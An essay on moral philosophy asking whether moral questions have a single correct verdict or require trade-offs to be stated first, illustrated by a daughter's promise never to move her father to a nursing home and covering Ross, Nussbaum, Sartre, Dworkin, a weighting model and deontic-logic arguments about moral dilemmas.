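# Does moral reasoning yield one correct verdict, or must value trade-offs be stated before acting?

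## What the two views claim

Moral reasoning aims to settle what someone morally ought to do. It gets hard when two things that matter conflict, and people disagree about what a good answer looks like in those cases. On the single-verdict view, a moral question has one correct answer once the facts and the values are fixed, and that answer may be that either option is permissible. On the trade-offs-first view, anyone who acts or makes a recommendation must first state which values conflict and what each option gives up. The disagreement concerns doctors, clergy and friends, and lately also the makers of AI systems that people ask for advice.

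A daughter promised her father that she would never move him to a nursing home. He is no longer safe at home, and her own health is failing. She asks two advisers what to do. The first tells her to move him. The second doesn't recommend either choice, but explains what each would involve. If her father moves, he will be safer and she may recover, but she will have broken her word and he will lose the home he wanted to stay in. If he stays, she keeps her word, but they both go on living with the danger and exhaustion. The second adviser then asks whether she meant to promise her father a particular house or to promise that she wouldn't abandon him.

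Many people have been in her position. The University of Kentucky's *Be careful of the promises you make* (2024), which offers advice for caregivers, describes the request to stay at home until death as common, hard to refuse and often harder to honour. *Entangled in uncertainty* (van Wijngaarden, van der Wedden and colleagues, 2018) analysed 47 interviews and six focus-group sessions with Dutch relatives of people with dementia. Some had promised soon after the diagnosis never to use a care home, and realised only later how much they had taken on. *Self-Help Groups within Nursing Homes*, a study from northeastern Italy, includes a woman named Regina who had told her mother, "I'll never let you go to a nursing home." After Regina developed several hernias and could no longer manage, she arranged the move herself and cried for a year.

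The blunt adviser has real counterparts too. In the Billy Graham Evangelistic Association's *I always promised my mother*, a carer whose mother has serious dementia asks whether God will be angry if she breaks the same promise. The columnist accepts that she made the promise sincerely but tells her to do what is best for her mother, even if that means breaking it.

### The terms

A value is something that matters, so a choice is better if it serves that value and worse if it damages it. The daughter's choice involves at least four values: keeping faith with her father, his safety, his say over where he lives, and her own health. In *Until death do us part*, a study of adult children whose parents moved into nursing homes, the children said that persuading a parent to go meant balancing the parent's autonomy against the parent's safety and well-being.

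A moral reason is a fact that counts for or against an act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains that a reason, in general, favours doing something, or makes a case for it. The daughter's promise is a reason to keep her father at home, and the danger to him there is a reason to move him. Each can be a good reason even though she cannot act on both.

A pro tanto duty is a duty that counts in favour of an act but that other duties can outweigh. The British philosopher W. D. Ross called it a "prima facie duty", but in *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (1930) he apologised for the phrase because it suggests an appearance that may be illusory, whereas he meant an objective feature of the situation. Several of the kinds he listed apply to the daughter. Her promise creates a duty of fidelity, whatever her father did for her as a child creates a duty of gratitude,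 and her ability to make his life safer creates a duty of beneficence. Her own health doesn't fit the list well, because the one kind of duty that concerns oneself covers virtue and intelligence. It is still a reason for her to weigh, and it also limits how much care she can give him.

An all-things-considered verdict is the judgement of what someone ought to do once she has taken every relevant reason into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) offers a way to state such a verdict that fits the daughter's case well. As a matter of fidelity, she ought to keep her father at home; as a matter of beneficence, she ought to move him; she cannot do both; and, both considered, she ought to move him. The same form also allows the opposite verdict, that she ought to keep him at home. The outweighed duty remains. Ross wrote that when we rightly break a promise in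 order to relieve someone's distress, we "do not for a moment cease to recognize" the duty to keep it.

Values are fixed when their ranking or relative weights are already settled for the case at hand. The daughter's values are not fixed if she knows only that her promise and her father's safety both matter, and not how much each counts against the other. They would be fixed if she had settled, for example, that his safety comes before her promise whenever staying at home puts his life at risk.

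Demaree-Cotton and Kahane report in *Moral Dilemmas* that moral psychology usually defines a moral trade-off as a choice in which a gain in one moral value means a loss in another, and they point out that this definition includes many choices that nobody would worry about.

### Trivial and hard trade-offs

Ross's own example is one of those. Someone has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose, but he could prevent a serious accident or help its victims by breaking the appointment, and he should break it. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane use nearly the same story, with a coffee date and a child who collapses in the street. They call the trade-off trivial because it is easy to see which consideration matters more and easy to live with the choice afterwards. A rescuer who brooded over the missed coffee would have misjudged how much a coffee date matters.

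People who hold the trade-offs-first view want only hard trade-offs stated, not ones of this size. On Demaree-Cotton and Kahane's account, a trade-off is hard when every option has at least one strong moral reason against it and it is fitting to feel torn. What a person actually feels does not decide whether a trade-off is hard, since someone can torment himself over a cancelled coffee or be too jaded to feel anything about a choice between two lives. Philosophers often reserve the term "genuine moral dilemma" for a narrower case, in which someone ought to do each of two things, cannot do both, and neither duty overrides the other.

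A moral choice can be hard in two ways, which need not occur together. A person may be unable to tell which reason is weightier, or she may know but still have to override a weighty reason. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane illustrate the second with a soldier who has to leave injured civilians to die because helping them would endanger his comrades and break direct orders. He may be sure that he is acting rightly and still be justified in finding it terrible.

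*The Health Care Promises We Cannot Keep*, from KFF Health News, gives a less extreme example. Matt Perrin had promised his mother that he would never take away her independence. As her Alzheimer's disease progressed, she began calling her children while out driving, lost and confused, so he took her car keys. Few people would call that a difficult decision, but it still broke his promise, and his mother was furious. When he later moved her to assisted living, he said he felt "a guilt that I had never felt before." *Care Deliberations of Family Carers of People Living With Dementia* quotes Sonja, a carer who moved her father to a care home when she had reached her own limits. She felt that she had betrayed his trust, but she also felt relief.

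Some experimental evidence supports the idea that choices are difficult because people care about both sides. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane describe a 2012 study by Krosch and colleagues, who gave people dilemmas and asked which values would guide their choice. The more participants endorsed the values behind the option they rejected, the harder they found the choice and the more they expected to worry that they had got it wrong. The dilemmas were hypothetical, so the result is evidence about how people judge such cases and only indirectly about what it is like to face one.

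The daughter's trade-off is hard by either test. She may be unsure whether the promise or the danger matters more, and even if she were sure, she would still be overriding something serious.

### Four questions

It is tempting to hear the two advisers as giving rival answers to one question. There are at least four questions in play:

1. Is there a correct answer to whether she should move her father?
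2. If there is, can anyone know what it is?
3. Must she notice the conflict before she acts?
4. Must an adviser state the conflict to her?

On the single-verdict view, there is one correct answer once the facts and values are fixed. Someone can hold this view without thinking that the daughter has fixed her values or that the answer would be easy to find. On the trade-offs-first view, people must notice and state the trade-offs between their values before acting. By itself, this leaves open whether a correct answer exists.

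Ross thought that in a conflict one act is our actual duty, but that we never know for certain which one it is. We study the situation until we reach a considered opinion, and then we act on it and take what he called a moral risk. Suppose that all the evidence favours moving the father, the daughter moves him, and the move turns out to be the worse course for reasons nobody could have foreseen. For Ross, keeping him at home was the right act all along, although nobody should blame her for moving him.

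The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral reasoning separates whether values are comparable from how a person should deliberate about them. Even if all values were comparable on one scale, we might understand that scale so poorly that trying to use it would make us reason badly.

One can bring out a trade-off to three degrees, by noticing it, telling others about it or handing it over. Noticing means recognising the trade-off in one's own reasoning, and much of this consists of selecting which considerations count. Sartre (1946), in *Existentialism is a Humanism*, described a pupil in occupied France who lived alone with his mother and had to choose between staying with her and leaving to fight with the Free French. According to the encyclopedia's entry, the young man gave his mother and the Free French an importance he did not give to eating French cheese or wearing a uniform.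 This means he had already selected which considerations counted. Noticing can also be tacit, and someone in an emergency, such as a driver who has to swerve, should act even if there is no time for that.

Telling means stating the trade-off to the person concerned. An adviser can do this and still make a firm recommendation, as in "You should move him, and you will be breaking a promise that mattered to both of you." The adviser who said only "Move him" may have noticed everything that his colleague noticed, but he did not tell the person he was advising.

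Handing over means leaving the choice to that person once she has heard what is at stake. Saying only "It's up to you" leaves her the choice without telling her what is at stake. For some families in the Dutch interviews by van Wijngaarden and colleagues, a professional instead decided that the move had become inevitable, and several relatives said this was a deep relief.

### How the answers combine

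If the two views answer different questions, a person should be able to accept both, only one, or neither. Recognisable positions exist for all four combinations.

Ross accepts that there is one correct answer, and he wants the person deciding to at least notice the conflict, since they have to study the competing duties to form an opinion at all. He was writing about a person's own deliberation, not about advice. An adviser who agrees with him and also thinks the daughter is entitled to hear about the duty she will override goes one step further and tells her about it.

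Some consequentialists accept that there is one correct answer but deny that the conflict must always be stated. An act-consequentialist holds that the right act is the one with the best consequences. *Publicity in morality* explains that the standard form of the theory judges recommending by the same test, so an act can be right even when it would be wrong to recommend it, even in private. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick accepted this and added, in a passage that Pomona College reproduces, that utilitarians had better keep fairly quiet about that opinion too. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend him in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), but they also accept that consequentialists have strong reasons to favour openness in most circumstances. By the same reasoning, an adviser who holds this view may leave out the daughter's promise if mentioning it would only make her miserable.

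Nussbaum (2000), in *The Costs of Tragedy*, is among those who doubt that every case has a right option, and she wants people to face the conflict. She distinguishes the obvious question, "what shall we do?", from the tragic question, whether any of the available options is free from serious moral wrongdoing. She thinks people should ask the tragic question where it is pertinent. She belongs in this group with a qualification, because one option may be less bad than another even when neither is free of wrong. Someone who thought the daughter's two options could not be ranked would fit better.

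Sartre denied that any doctrine could settle his pupil's question. According to Renodus' study guide *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, he replied, "You are free, therefore choose." Sartre described the conflict at length when he told the story, but he did not require the pupil to list what would be lost before choosing.

The table gives each position with the sort of thing its holder might tell the daughter.

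| | The trade-off must come out first | It need not |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Ross, with a duty to tell added: "Move him. You will be breaking a real promise, and you should know that before you do it." | A consequentialist of Sidgwick's kind: "Move him." |
| No one correct answer | Nussbaum, where no option is free of wrong: "Whichever you choose, you will wrong someone. Face that before you choose." | Sartre: "You are free. Choose." |

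The advice the daughter gets is therefore poor evidence of whether the adviser believes there is a right answer. The one who said "Move him" may think this is the correct verdict, or he may think there isn't one and she needs somebody to pick. His colleague, who set out the losses and asked about the promise, may believe that nothing settles the matter, or he may have been sure from the start that her father should move.

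## How fixed values can determine one answer

An adviser who thinks there is a correct verdict about moving the father needs an account of what makes it correct. Philosophers have offered several, which differ mainly over how many basic values there are and how those values combine.

### One basic value

Monism is the view that there is only one basic value, and utilitarianism is its best-known version. On a crude act utilitarianism, an act is permissible if and only if it causes the greatest total amount of pleasure. Conflicts can still arise, but only between amounts of the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* gives the example of Jenny, who can take either Joe or Jack to a party. Jack would enjoy it more, so she ought to take Jack. In the daughter's case, a utilitarian would likewise weigh her father's homesickness after a move against the injuries he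 would avoid and the health she would recover. Her promise would count only through its effects, such as his distress if she broke it.

John Stuart Mill argued that there must be one ultimate principle to decide between other principles when they conflict. His argument assumes, as Sidgwick spelled out, that two conflicting considerations can be reconciled rationally only by a third that is more general and better supported than either. If Sidgwick was right, a person with several basic values could never rationally settle a conflict between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to resist this conclusion, drawn from the work of John Rawls. Rawls thought that people can revise particular judgements in the light of principles, and principles in the light of judgements, until the whole set is coherent, without any principle ranking above all the others. His account shows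 that we don't have to accept Sidgwick's assumption, but it doesn't guarantee that two people who reason this way will reach the same conclusions.

Ross rejected the one-value account largely because of promises. Suppose that keeping a promise to one man would produce 1,000 units of good, while another act would produce 1,001 units for a second man, who has been promised nothing. If the other effects are equal, a utilitarian must favour the second act, and Ross thought that hardly anyone would agree on reflection. Utilitarians answered that the other effects are never equal, because keeping a promise strengthens general trust and breaking one weakens it. If the gain in trust is worth x and the loss y, keeping the promise produces 1,000 + x and breaking it produces 1,001 − y. Ross replied by supposing that the immediate benefit of breaking it is 1,000 + x + y + z. Subtracting y leaves 1,000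 + x + z, so the utilitarian has to recommend breaking the promise however small z is. Ross also imagined two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Keeping it could not affect general trust, but Ross thought the man was still bound by it.

The father would be in a similar position if his memory had failed so badly that he could never know the promise was broken. Ross would say the daughter still owes him something, while a crude utilitarian would say the promise has almost stopped mattering. Ross's argument rests on what thoughtful people believe about promises, which he treated as the data of ethics. It has little force against someone who doesn't share those beliefs or who thinks they are only a useful habit.

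### A strict ranking

A person can accept several basic values and still reach a verdict every time if the values are ranked in a fixed order. Philosophers call this ranking lexical because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. In *Morality and Practical Reasons*, Portmore distinguishes reasons that outweigh others from reasons that override them. If health reasons overrode work reasons, the weakest health reason would beat the strongest reason to stay at work.

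Furlan's *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* lists several bioethicists who rank principles in this way. Tristram Engelhardt put autonomy above beneficence, so the father's say over where he lives would presumably come before his safety. Robert Veatch put principles that don't concern consequences above those that do, so the promise would come before any gain in health. Bernard Gert, Charles Culver and K. Danner Clouser put avoiding harm above their other principles. Their ranking and Veatch's are only partial, so conflicts between principles of the same rank remain.

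The problem with a strict ranking is that the smallest claim at the top overrides the largest claim below it. If promises always come first, someone who has agreed to meet a friend must walk past the accident. Treating every principle as exceptionless is worse still. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* points out that if one principle makes every act of one type wrong and another makes every act of a second type right, an act of both types shows that one of the principles is false. On that view, the apparent conflict was only a mistake about the principles, which is hard to believe in the daughter's case.

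### Several duties and one verdict

Ross recognized several basic duties without ranking them completely. He thought that the duty not to harm others is generally more binding than the duty to benefit them, but he gave no general rules for comparing duties. He said that judging a particular case is like judging a poem that is beautiful in some respects and not in others, because nobody deduces how beautiful the whole poem is from a list of its merits and faults.

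Critics have found this unsatisfying. Ross denied that there was a general method, but he also wrote of the "greatest balance" of prima facie rightness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this phrase suggests a quantity that could in principle be added up. If there is no such quantity, it is hard to say what a person who judges badly has got wrong. The encyclopedia suggests that calling one duty stronger adds nothing to the judgement that, having considered both, one should act on it.

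Ross's theory shows that value pluralism is compatible with a single verdict. Pluralism is the view that there is more than one basic value, which doesn't settle how many correct answers a given choice has. Even a monist can face a choice with two equally good answers, as Jenny would if Joe and Jack were going to enjoy the party equally.

A person can judge that safety matters more than a promise in a particular case without treating the two as amounts of one thing, or thinking that promises matter only as a means to safety. If the daughter moves her father, he will be safer, but neither of them will get back what the promise protected.

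### Dworkin's right-answer thesis

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued, first about law, that even bitterly contested questions usually have right answers. In a New York case of 1889 that he often discussed, a young man had murdered his grandfather to inherit under the will. The statute on wills, read literally, gave him the property, but the court refused to let him profit from his crime. Dworkin thought judges in such cases look for the answer that best fits and justifies the law as a whole, and he imagined an ideal judge, Hercules, with enough time and skill to find it.

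In *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), Dworkin defended a similar view of morality. He distinguished being uncertain about a question from holding that it has no answer. A person who has gone through the arguments about the father and still can't decide is entitled to say "I don't know." If she says there is no right answer, she is making a further claim, and she needs to argue for it just as much as someone who says "Move him." Dworkin also thought that values, properly understood, support one another, so many apparent conflicts come from misreading one of the values involved.

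The point about uncertainty is correct, and it refutes the common inference that a question has no answer because people disagree about it. But anyone who says the daughter's question has one right answer also needs an argument, and Dworkin's distinction doesn't provide one. His claim that values fit together would provide one if it were true, but that claim is much more controversial.

### The daughter's case in numbers

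A small additive model shows how fixed values could produce a verdict. It scores each option from 0 to 1 on three values, multiplies each score by that value's weight, and adds the results. The scores are invented for illustration and leave out the father's say over where he lives, which overlaps with the promise.

| | Promise | His safety | Her health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep him at home | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
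| Nursing home | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Let the weights be *p* for the promise, *s* for his safety and *h* for her health, with *p* + *s* + *h* = 1. Keeping him at home scores *p* + 0.3*s* + 0.2*h*, and the nursing home scores 0.9*s* + 0.8*h*. Home is therefore ahead by

*p* − 0.6*s* − 0.6*h* = *p* − 0.6(1 − *p*) = 1.6*p* − 0.6.

This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than 0.375. The split of the remaining weight between his safety and her health doesn't matter, because the nursing home leads by 0.6 on both.

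| Weights (promise, safety, health) | Home | Nursing home | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.43 | Keep him at home |
| 0.25, 0.45, 0.3 | 0.445 | 0.645 | Move him |

Two people could agree on every fact about the father and disagree only about the weights, and each would reach a definite verdict.

Fixed values determine one answer only if the facts are settled too, because the facts determine the scores. Suppose the daughter learns that a night carer is available, which raises the safety and health scores for staying at home to 0.6 each. With the weights in the bottom row of the table, home now scores 0.70 against 0.645, so the verdict changes even though her values are the same.

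The rankings must be complete, so that the options can be compared on each value and overall. The weights must also be definite, though they needn't always be exact. If she is sure that the promise should carry at least 0.4 of the total weight, that is enough to keep her father at home. If she can say only that it should carry between 0.3 and 0.45, her values aren't fixed enough to determine one answer.

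### The argument, premise by premise

The argument behind the single-verdict view runs as follows:

1. The facts and the values together settle what the daughter ought to do.
2. They rank all of her options, so that of any two, either one is better or they are equally good.
3. Therefore one verdict follows: she should take the best option or, if several are equally best, she may take any of them.

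The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes morality as a function that takes in considerations and gives out verdicts such as "permissible" or "required". A function has only one output for any given input, so this description already assumes the opening premise and can't be evidence for it. Most people would accept a weaker claim, that two cases alike in every fact and every value can't differ in what someone ought to do. This rules out different verdicts for identical cases, but it doesn't show that each case has a verdict.

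The answer also depends on which values count. The daughter's promise gives her a moral reason, while her failing health gives her a reason of self-interest and perhaps a moral one as well. Normative pluralism, which is distinct from value pluralism, holds that morality and self-interest give separate verdicts and that no higher standard decides between them. Portmore's example is a chess player in check. The rules of chess require him to move his king, etiquette requires him to resign, and self-interest favours offering a draw before his opponent notices how weak his position is. Morality requires him to text his wife, as he promised, though the rules forbid phones. If normative pluralists are right, there may be one answer to what the daughter morally ought to do and another to what would be best for her, but no fact about what she ought to do overall. The single-verdict view could still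 be true of morality, but it would not tell the daughter which answer to act on.

Critics most often attack the premise about ranking, usually because they think some options are too different to rank. But even if every pair of options can be compared, the comparisons may not produce a single ranking. The philosopher Frances Kamm described someone who has promised to meet a friend at a café and sees a child in a burning building on the way. He can save the child and be badly burned, keep his promise, or stand and watch. If he could only save the child or watch, he would be permitted to watch. But since he can also go to the café, he may not just watch, because going there would spare him the burns and keep his promise. One explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes but does not treat as settled, is that the weight of a reason depends on the alternative. On this view,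 avoiding burns is a powerful reason to watch rather than save the child, but it is no reason to watch rather than go to the café, since he avoids burns either way.

This still allows a verdict, since one can work out which of the three acts are permissible. But it counts against any model that scores each option separately before comparing them, as the table of scores for the daughter does.

The single-verdict view handles ties more easily. If the promise has a weight of exactly 0.375, the two options score the same, and the view counts "the daughter may choose either" as the one correct answer. But a slight change breaks the tie. If the weight rises to 0.376, she must keep her father at home. In real cases where people feel free to choose, such small changes seldom remove that freedom. Someone who may either save the child or stay out of the fire may still stay out if the child is holding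 a small dog, even though saving both would be a little better. If moral freedom came only from ties, adding the dog would make the rescue compulsory.

This casts doubt on the step from the ranking to the verdict, which assumes that a person ought always to take the best option. Some philosophers reject that assumption by giving each reason two weights, one for how well it can justify an act and another for how well it can require one. In the encyclopedia's example, avoiding severe burns has a justifying weight of 500 and a requiring weight of 5, while saving the child has 100 of each. An act is permissible if no alternative's requiring weight exceeds its justifying weight. Staying out is permissible because 500 is more than 100, and going in is permissible because 100 is more than 5, though going in is still the better act.

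The daughter's health may work in the same way. It could make moving her father permissible but not required, even if keeping him at home would be morally better. The correct verdict would then be "You may do either", although the two options are not equally good. This may be the most plausible verdict in her case, and an adviser who only compared the total value of each option would miss it.

### Whether a reason keeps its weight

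The additive model assumes that once someone knows how much promises matter, she can give them the same weight in the daughter's case. Moral particularists deny this, holding that a fact which is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason for the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of illegality, which is usually a reason not to do something but can be a reason to do it if the person is protesting against a law that intrudes on private life.

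Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, argues that a promise made under coercion may give no reason at all to keep it. The daughter's promise could lose its force if her father had threatened to disown her unless she made it, or if he later released her from it. Ross would resist Dancy's general claim, since he thought that keeping a promise always counts in an act's favour. He might reply that a coerced promise isn't really a promise. Others accept that reasons vary with context but think morality still has principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Horty and Mark Schroeder have both argued that general principles can explain the variation.

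The combined weight of several reasons is also not always the sum of their separate weights. Heat and rain may each be a reason not to go for a run, but together they can be a weaker reason than either alone, because the rain makes the heat more bearable. In the daughter's case, part of the danger to her father at home may come from her own exhaustion. If so, scoring his safety and her health separately counts the exhaustion twice, which makes the nursing home look better than it should. A common remedy is to add up only basic reasons, such as the harm each person would suffer, and leave out reasons that derive from others.

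These doubts weaken the single-verdict view less than they may seem to. If the promise has a definite weight in this case, there can be one correct answer here, whatever promises weigh elsewhere. But the doubts do undermine the idea that an adviser could work out the weights once and apply them to everyone who asks.

### Specifying instead of weighing

Henry Richardson, an American philosopher, thinks people rely too much on weighing principles against each other. Furlan reports that he objected to the "arbitrariness and lack of rational grounding" of doing this by intuition. If one adviser feels that the promise matters more and another feels that safety does, neither has given the other a reason. Richardson proposed making the conflicting norms more specific until it is clear what they require in the particular case.

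The adviser invited the daughter to do this by asking whether she had promised her father a particular house or promised not to abandon him. She might start from "Never move him to a nursing home" and arrive at "Never leave him to be cared for by people who don't know him, and never move him while he can be safe at home." If he can no longer be safe at home, and she visits every day and knows the staff, moving him may not break the promise as she now understands it.

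In the model, this changes a score but not the weights. Suppose that moving him and visiting daily would keep 0.7 of what she promised, so that the nursing home's score for the promise rises from 0 in the original table to 0.7. Home would then score higher overall only if the promise had more than two-thirds of the total weight. Even with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which previously favoured home, the nursing home would score 0.78 and home 0.63.

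A tired daughter has a strong motive to conclude that she never promised what her father thought she did. Richardson guards against this by requiring coherence. A specified norm should fit with the other commitments she accepts on reflection, and she should be able to explain why it is faithful to the original norm. That rules out some convenient readings but probably not all of them. When two readings are both coherent, she may have to ask which one respects the promise more, and this looks much like weighing again. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose textbook made principles central to medical ethics, specify their principles to avoid most conflicts and balance them when a conflict remains.

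The specifying may also never end. Furlan defends the thesis that nobody can list all the exceptions to moral principles in a finite or manageable way. If that is true, the daughter can't write a version of her promise that covers every future change in her father's illness, though she may still be able to write one that covers this year.

### Realism and relativism

A person can believe that fixed facts and values yield one answer without being a moral realist, someone who thinks that at least some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes about them. The claim is only that if the facts and values are fixed, one answer follows. It doesn't depend on where the values come from or whether one set of them is correct.

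A relativist, who thinks moral claims are true only relative to a person's or a society's values, can therefore accept that each set of values determines one answer. She can say that for someone who gives the promise half the total weight, the father ought to stay at home, and that for someone who gives it a quarter, he ought to move. She would reject the stronger claim that one set of weights is right for everybody. Dworkin's thesis depends on something like that stronger claim, and so does an adviser who tells the daughter that her weights are mistaken.

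Realism does not guarantee a single answer either. Ross believed there was one, and he was a realist who compared basic moral principles to the axioms of geometry. Another realist could accept the same principles and still think that the daughter faces a genuine moral dilemma, though there are logical arguments against the possibility of such dilemmas.

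## Whether every available option can be wrong

On the single-verdict view, a tie can mean that either option is permissible. But suppose the daughter ought to do each of two things and can do only one. Whichever she did, she would fail to do something she ought to have done, and no verdict could let her avoid wrongdoing. Philosophers call this a genuine moral dilemma and disagree about whether one can ever occur.

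The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* also requires that the agent be able to do either act on its own and that neither duty override the other. "Ought" here means ought all things considered, since everybody agrees that pro tanto duties conflict.

The condition about overriding excludes easy conflicts. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates argues that a man shouldn't return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has gone out of his mind. The borrower has a duty to return what he borrowed and a duty to protect people from harm, but protecting people clearly matters more here, and he can return it once his friend recovers.

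Not knowing which of two duties overrides the other doesn't make a dilemma either. The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus, who argued that moral dilemmas exist, described a doctor with two patients who need him equally and whom he can't both save. As Greenspan (1983) explains, Marcus meant that the doctor ought to save each of them, not that he is unsure whom to save.

The daughter could be in any of these positions. Her father's safety may clearly override her promise, one may override the other though she can't tell which, or both may bind her in full.

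### The student and Sophie

Sartre's student wanted to join the Free French partly because the Germans had killed his brother in 1940. But he was his mother's one consolation, and staying would almost certainly help her, while nobody could say whether one more volunteer would affect the war. Some philosophers think this uncertainty is the only difficulty, and that he ought to go if he would help defeat the Germans and stay if he wouldn't. Others think the two duties are equally weighty, or too different to rank.

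In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie that one of her two children may live and that she must choose which. If she refuses, both will die. The guard has told her the consequences of each option, so her dilemma doesn't come from uncertainty about them. A strict ranking of principles wouldn't resolve it either, because she has the same duty to protect each child.

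People who believe in dilemmas often ask their opponents what Sophie or the student should have done. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, replies that an opponent doesn't have to know, because failing to find an answer doesn't show that there is none, a point Dworkin also held. But McConnell concedes that he bears the burden of proof. Some cases look like dilemmas, so anyone who denies that they are needs a reason. Opponents have found reasons in deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission.

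### The argument from consistency

Let O stand for "she ought to" and C for "she can". Let A be keeping the father at home and B be making him safe, and suppose that only a nursing home can make him safe. A dilemma then consists of three claims: OA, OB and ¬C(A & B). These don't contradict each other. Even "she ought to do A and she ought not to do A" is not a formal contradiction, because the denial of OA is ¬OA, "it is not the case that she ought to do A", and this differs from O¬A, "she ought not to do A". To derive a contradiction, opponents add two principles:

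- **Deontic consistency**, OA → ¬O¬A. The same act can't be both required and forbidden.
- **Carry-over**, □(A → B) → (OA → OB). If doing A necessarily involves doing B, and she ought to do A, then she ought to do B. The box means "necessarily, given how the world works".

| Step | In symbols | In words | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OA | She ought to keep him at home. | Dilemma |
| 2 | OB | She ought to make him safe. | Dilemma |
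| 3 | ¬C(A & B) | She can't do both. | Dilemma |
| 4 | □(B → ¬A) | Making him safe involves not keeping him at home. | Step 3 |
| 5 | OB → O¬A | If she ought to make him safe, she ought not to keep him at home. | Step 4, carry-over |
| 6 | O¬A | She ought not to keep him at home. | Steps 2 and 5 |
| 7 | ¬O¬A | It is not the case that she ought not to keep him at home. | Step 1, consistency |

Steps 6 and 7 contradict each other, so anyone who believes in dilemmas has to reject one of the two principles.

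Deontic consistency is hard to reject because it follows from two claims that seem true by definition: whatever a person ought to do is permissible, and an act is permissible exactly when it is not the case that she ought not to do it. E. J. Lemmon, whose 1962 paper helped to start the modern debate, believed in dilemmas, yet he wrote that a logic of duty without deontic consistency would contain only truisms and paradoxes. McConnell points out that Lemmon and Bas van Fraassen, another defender of dilemmas, accepted carry-over. They could therefore answer this argument only by giving up deontic consistency.

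Walter Sinnott-Armstrong accepts this drawback and tries to reduce it. In *Moral Dilemmas and 'Ought and Ought Not'* (1987), he calls a version of this argument probably the strongest one against dilemmas. He thinks "you ought to do it" merely suggests "you may do it", just as "some of the guests have left" suggests that others are still there. A speaker can add that all the guests have left without contradicting himself. An adviser could likewise tell the daughter that she ought to keep her father at home and also ought not to. But Sinnott-Armstrong uses "ought" in a weak sense, for any option supported by a moral reason that no other reason overrides. An opponent who says that the daughter's two duties are tied and she may choose either could accept his description of her case almost word for word.

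More defenders of dilemmas reject carry-over. It is plausible in simple cases. If every citizen ought to vote, it seems to follow that some citizens ought to. But it faces the well-known Good Samaritan paradox. Nobody can help a robbery victim unless there has been a robbery, so if someone ought to help the victim, carry-over seems to imply that the robbery ought to have happened.

A defender could also hold that duties carry over to what follows from them by logic alone, but not to what follows only because of the facts. This proposal fits how Bernard Williams, the British philosopher whose 1965 essay *Ethical Consistency* shaped much of this debate, described conflicts. In Greek legend, Agamemnon has to sacrifice his daughter before a goddess will let his expedition leave for Troy, so he seemingly both ought and ought not to kill her. *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (Beirlaen,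 2011) explains that Williams restated this as a duty to further the expedition and a duty to refrain from killing. These duties are logically compatible, and Agamemnon could fulfil both if the goddess didn't stand in the way.

But the restriction would rule out a lot of ordinary reasoning. If the daughter ought to get her father to hospital tonight, and only an ambulance can take him, she ought to call an ambulance. That inference depends on a fact about transport, and few people would want to give it up.

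### The argument from "ought implies can"

Philosophers have written more about another argument, which uses two different principles:

- **"Ought" implies "can"**, OA → CA. If she ought to do something, she is able to do it.
- **Agglomeration**, (OA & OB) → O(A & B). If she ought to do each of two things, she ought to do both.

| Step | In symbols | In words | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OA | She ought to keep him at home. | Dilemma |
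| 2 | OB | She ought to make him safe. | Dilemma |
| 3 | ¬C(A & B) | She can't do both. | Dilemma |
| 4 | O(A & B) | She ought to do both. | Steps 1 and 2, agglomeration |
| 5 | ¬O(A & B) | It is not the case that she ought to do both. | Step 3, "ought" implies "can" |

In *Moral Dilemmas* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015), Nair supports the principle that "ought" implies "can" with an example about advice. If someone told Joan that she ought to draw a square circle, she could rightly complain that the advice was bad. The principle explains why, since it implies that advice to do the impossible is always false. Agglomeration, which merges two separate duties into a single duty to fulfil both, also seems natural. McConnell says that duty behaves in many ways like necessity, and if A and B are each necessary, then A and B together are necessary.

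Williams rejected agglomeration, the principle that if you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both. He wrote that someone who understands his conflict thinks "that he ought to do each of them", not that he ought to do both. He can do each of them, though not both, so the conflict is consistent with "ought" implying "can". Van Fraassen also rejected agglomeration.

Rejecting agglomeration, the rule that lets us combine separate duties into one, is a problem because we often need to combine duties. Beirlaen borrows an example from John Horty in which Smith ought by law to fight or perform alternative service but, as a pacifist, ought not to fight. Everyone would conclude that he ought to perform alternative service. To prove it, we need agglomeration to combine the two duties into a single duty to fight or serve, and not to fight, which entails serving.

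Beirlaen therefore proposes a restricted principle, on which two duties combine only if the person can fulfil both. Under this principle, Smith's duties combine but the daughter's don't. Sinnott-Armstrong had already called this restriction ad hoc unless it could be justified independently. Beirlaen justifies it by arguing that a duty to do both is plausible only where doing both is possible, which seems reasonable if one accepts that "ought" implies "can". The restriction doesn't help with the argument from consistency, because that argument doesn't use agglomeration.

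Marcus also argued against agglomeration, and she answered the charge that a moral code that produces dilemmas must be inconsistent. She defined a set of rules as consistent if there is a possible world in which people could obey all of them in all circumstances. The daughter's duties are consistent by this definition, since there could be a world in which parents never become frail. But that doesn't help someone whose father is frail decide what to do. Defence lawyers are in a similar position when a client commits perjury, because they owe the client confidentiality and the court candour.

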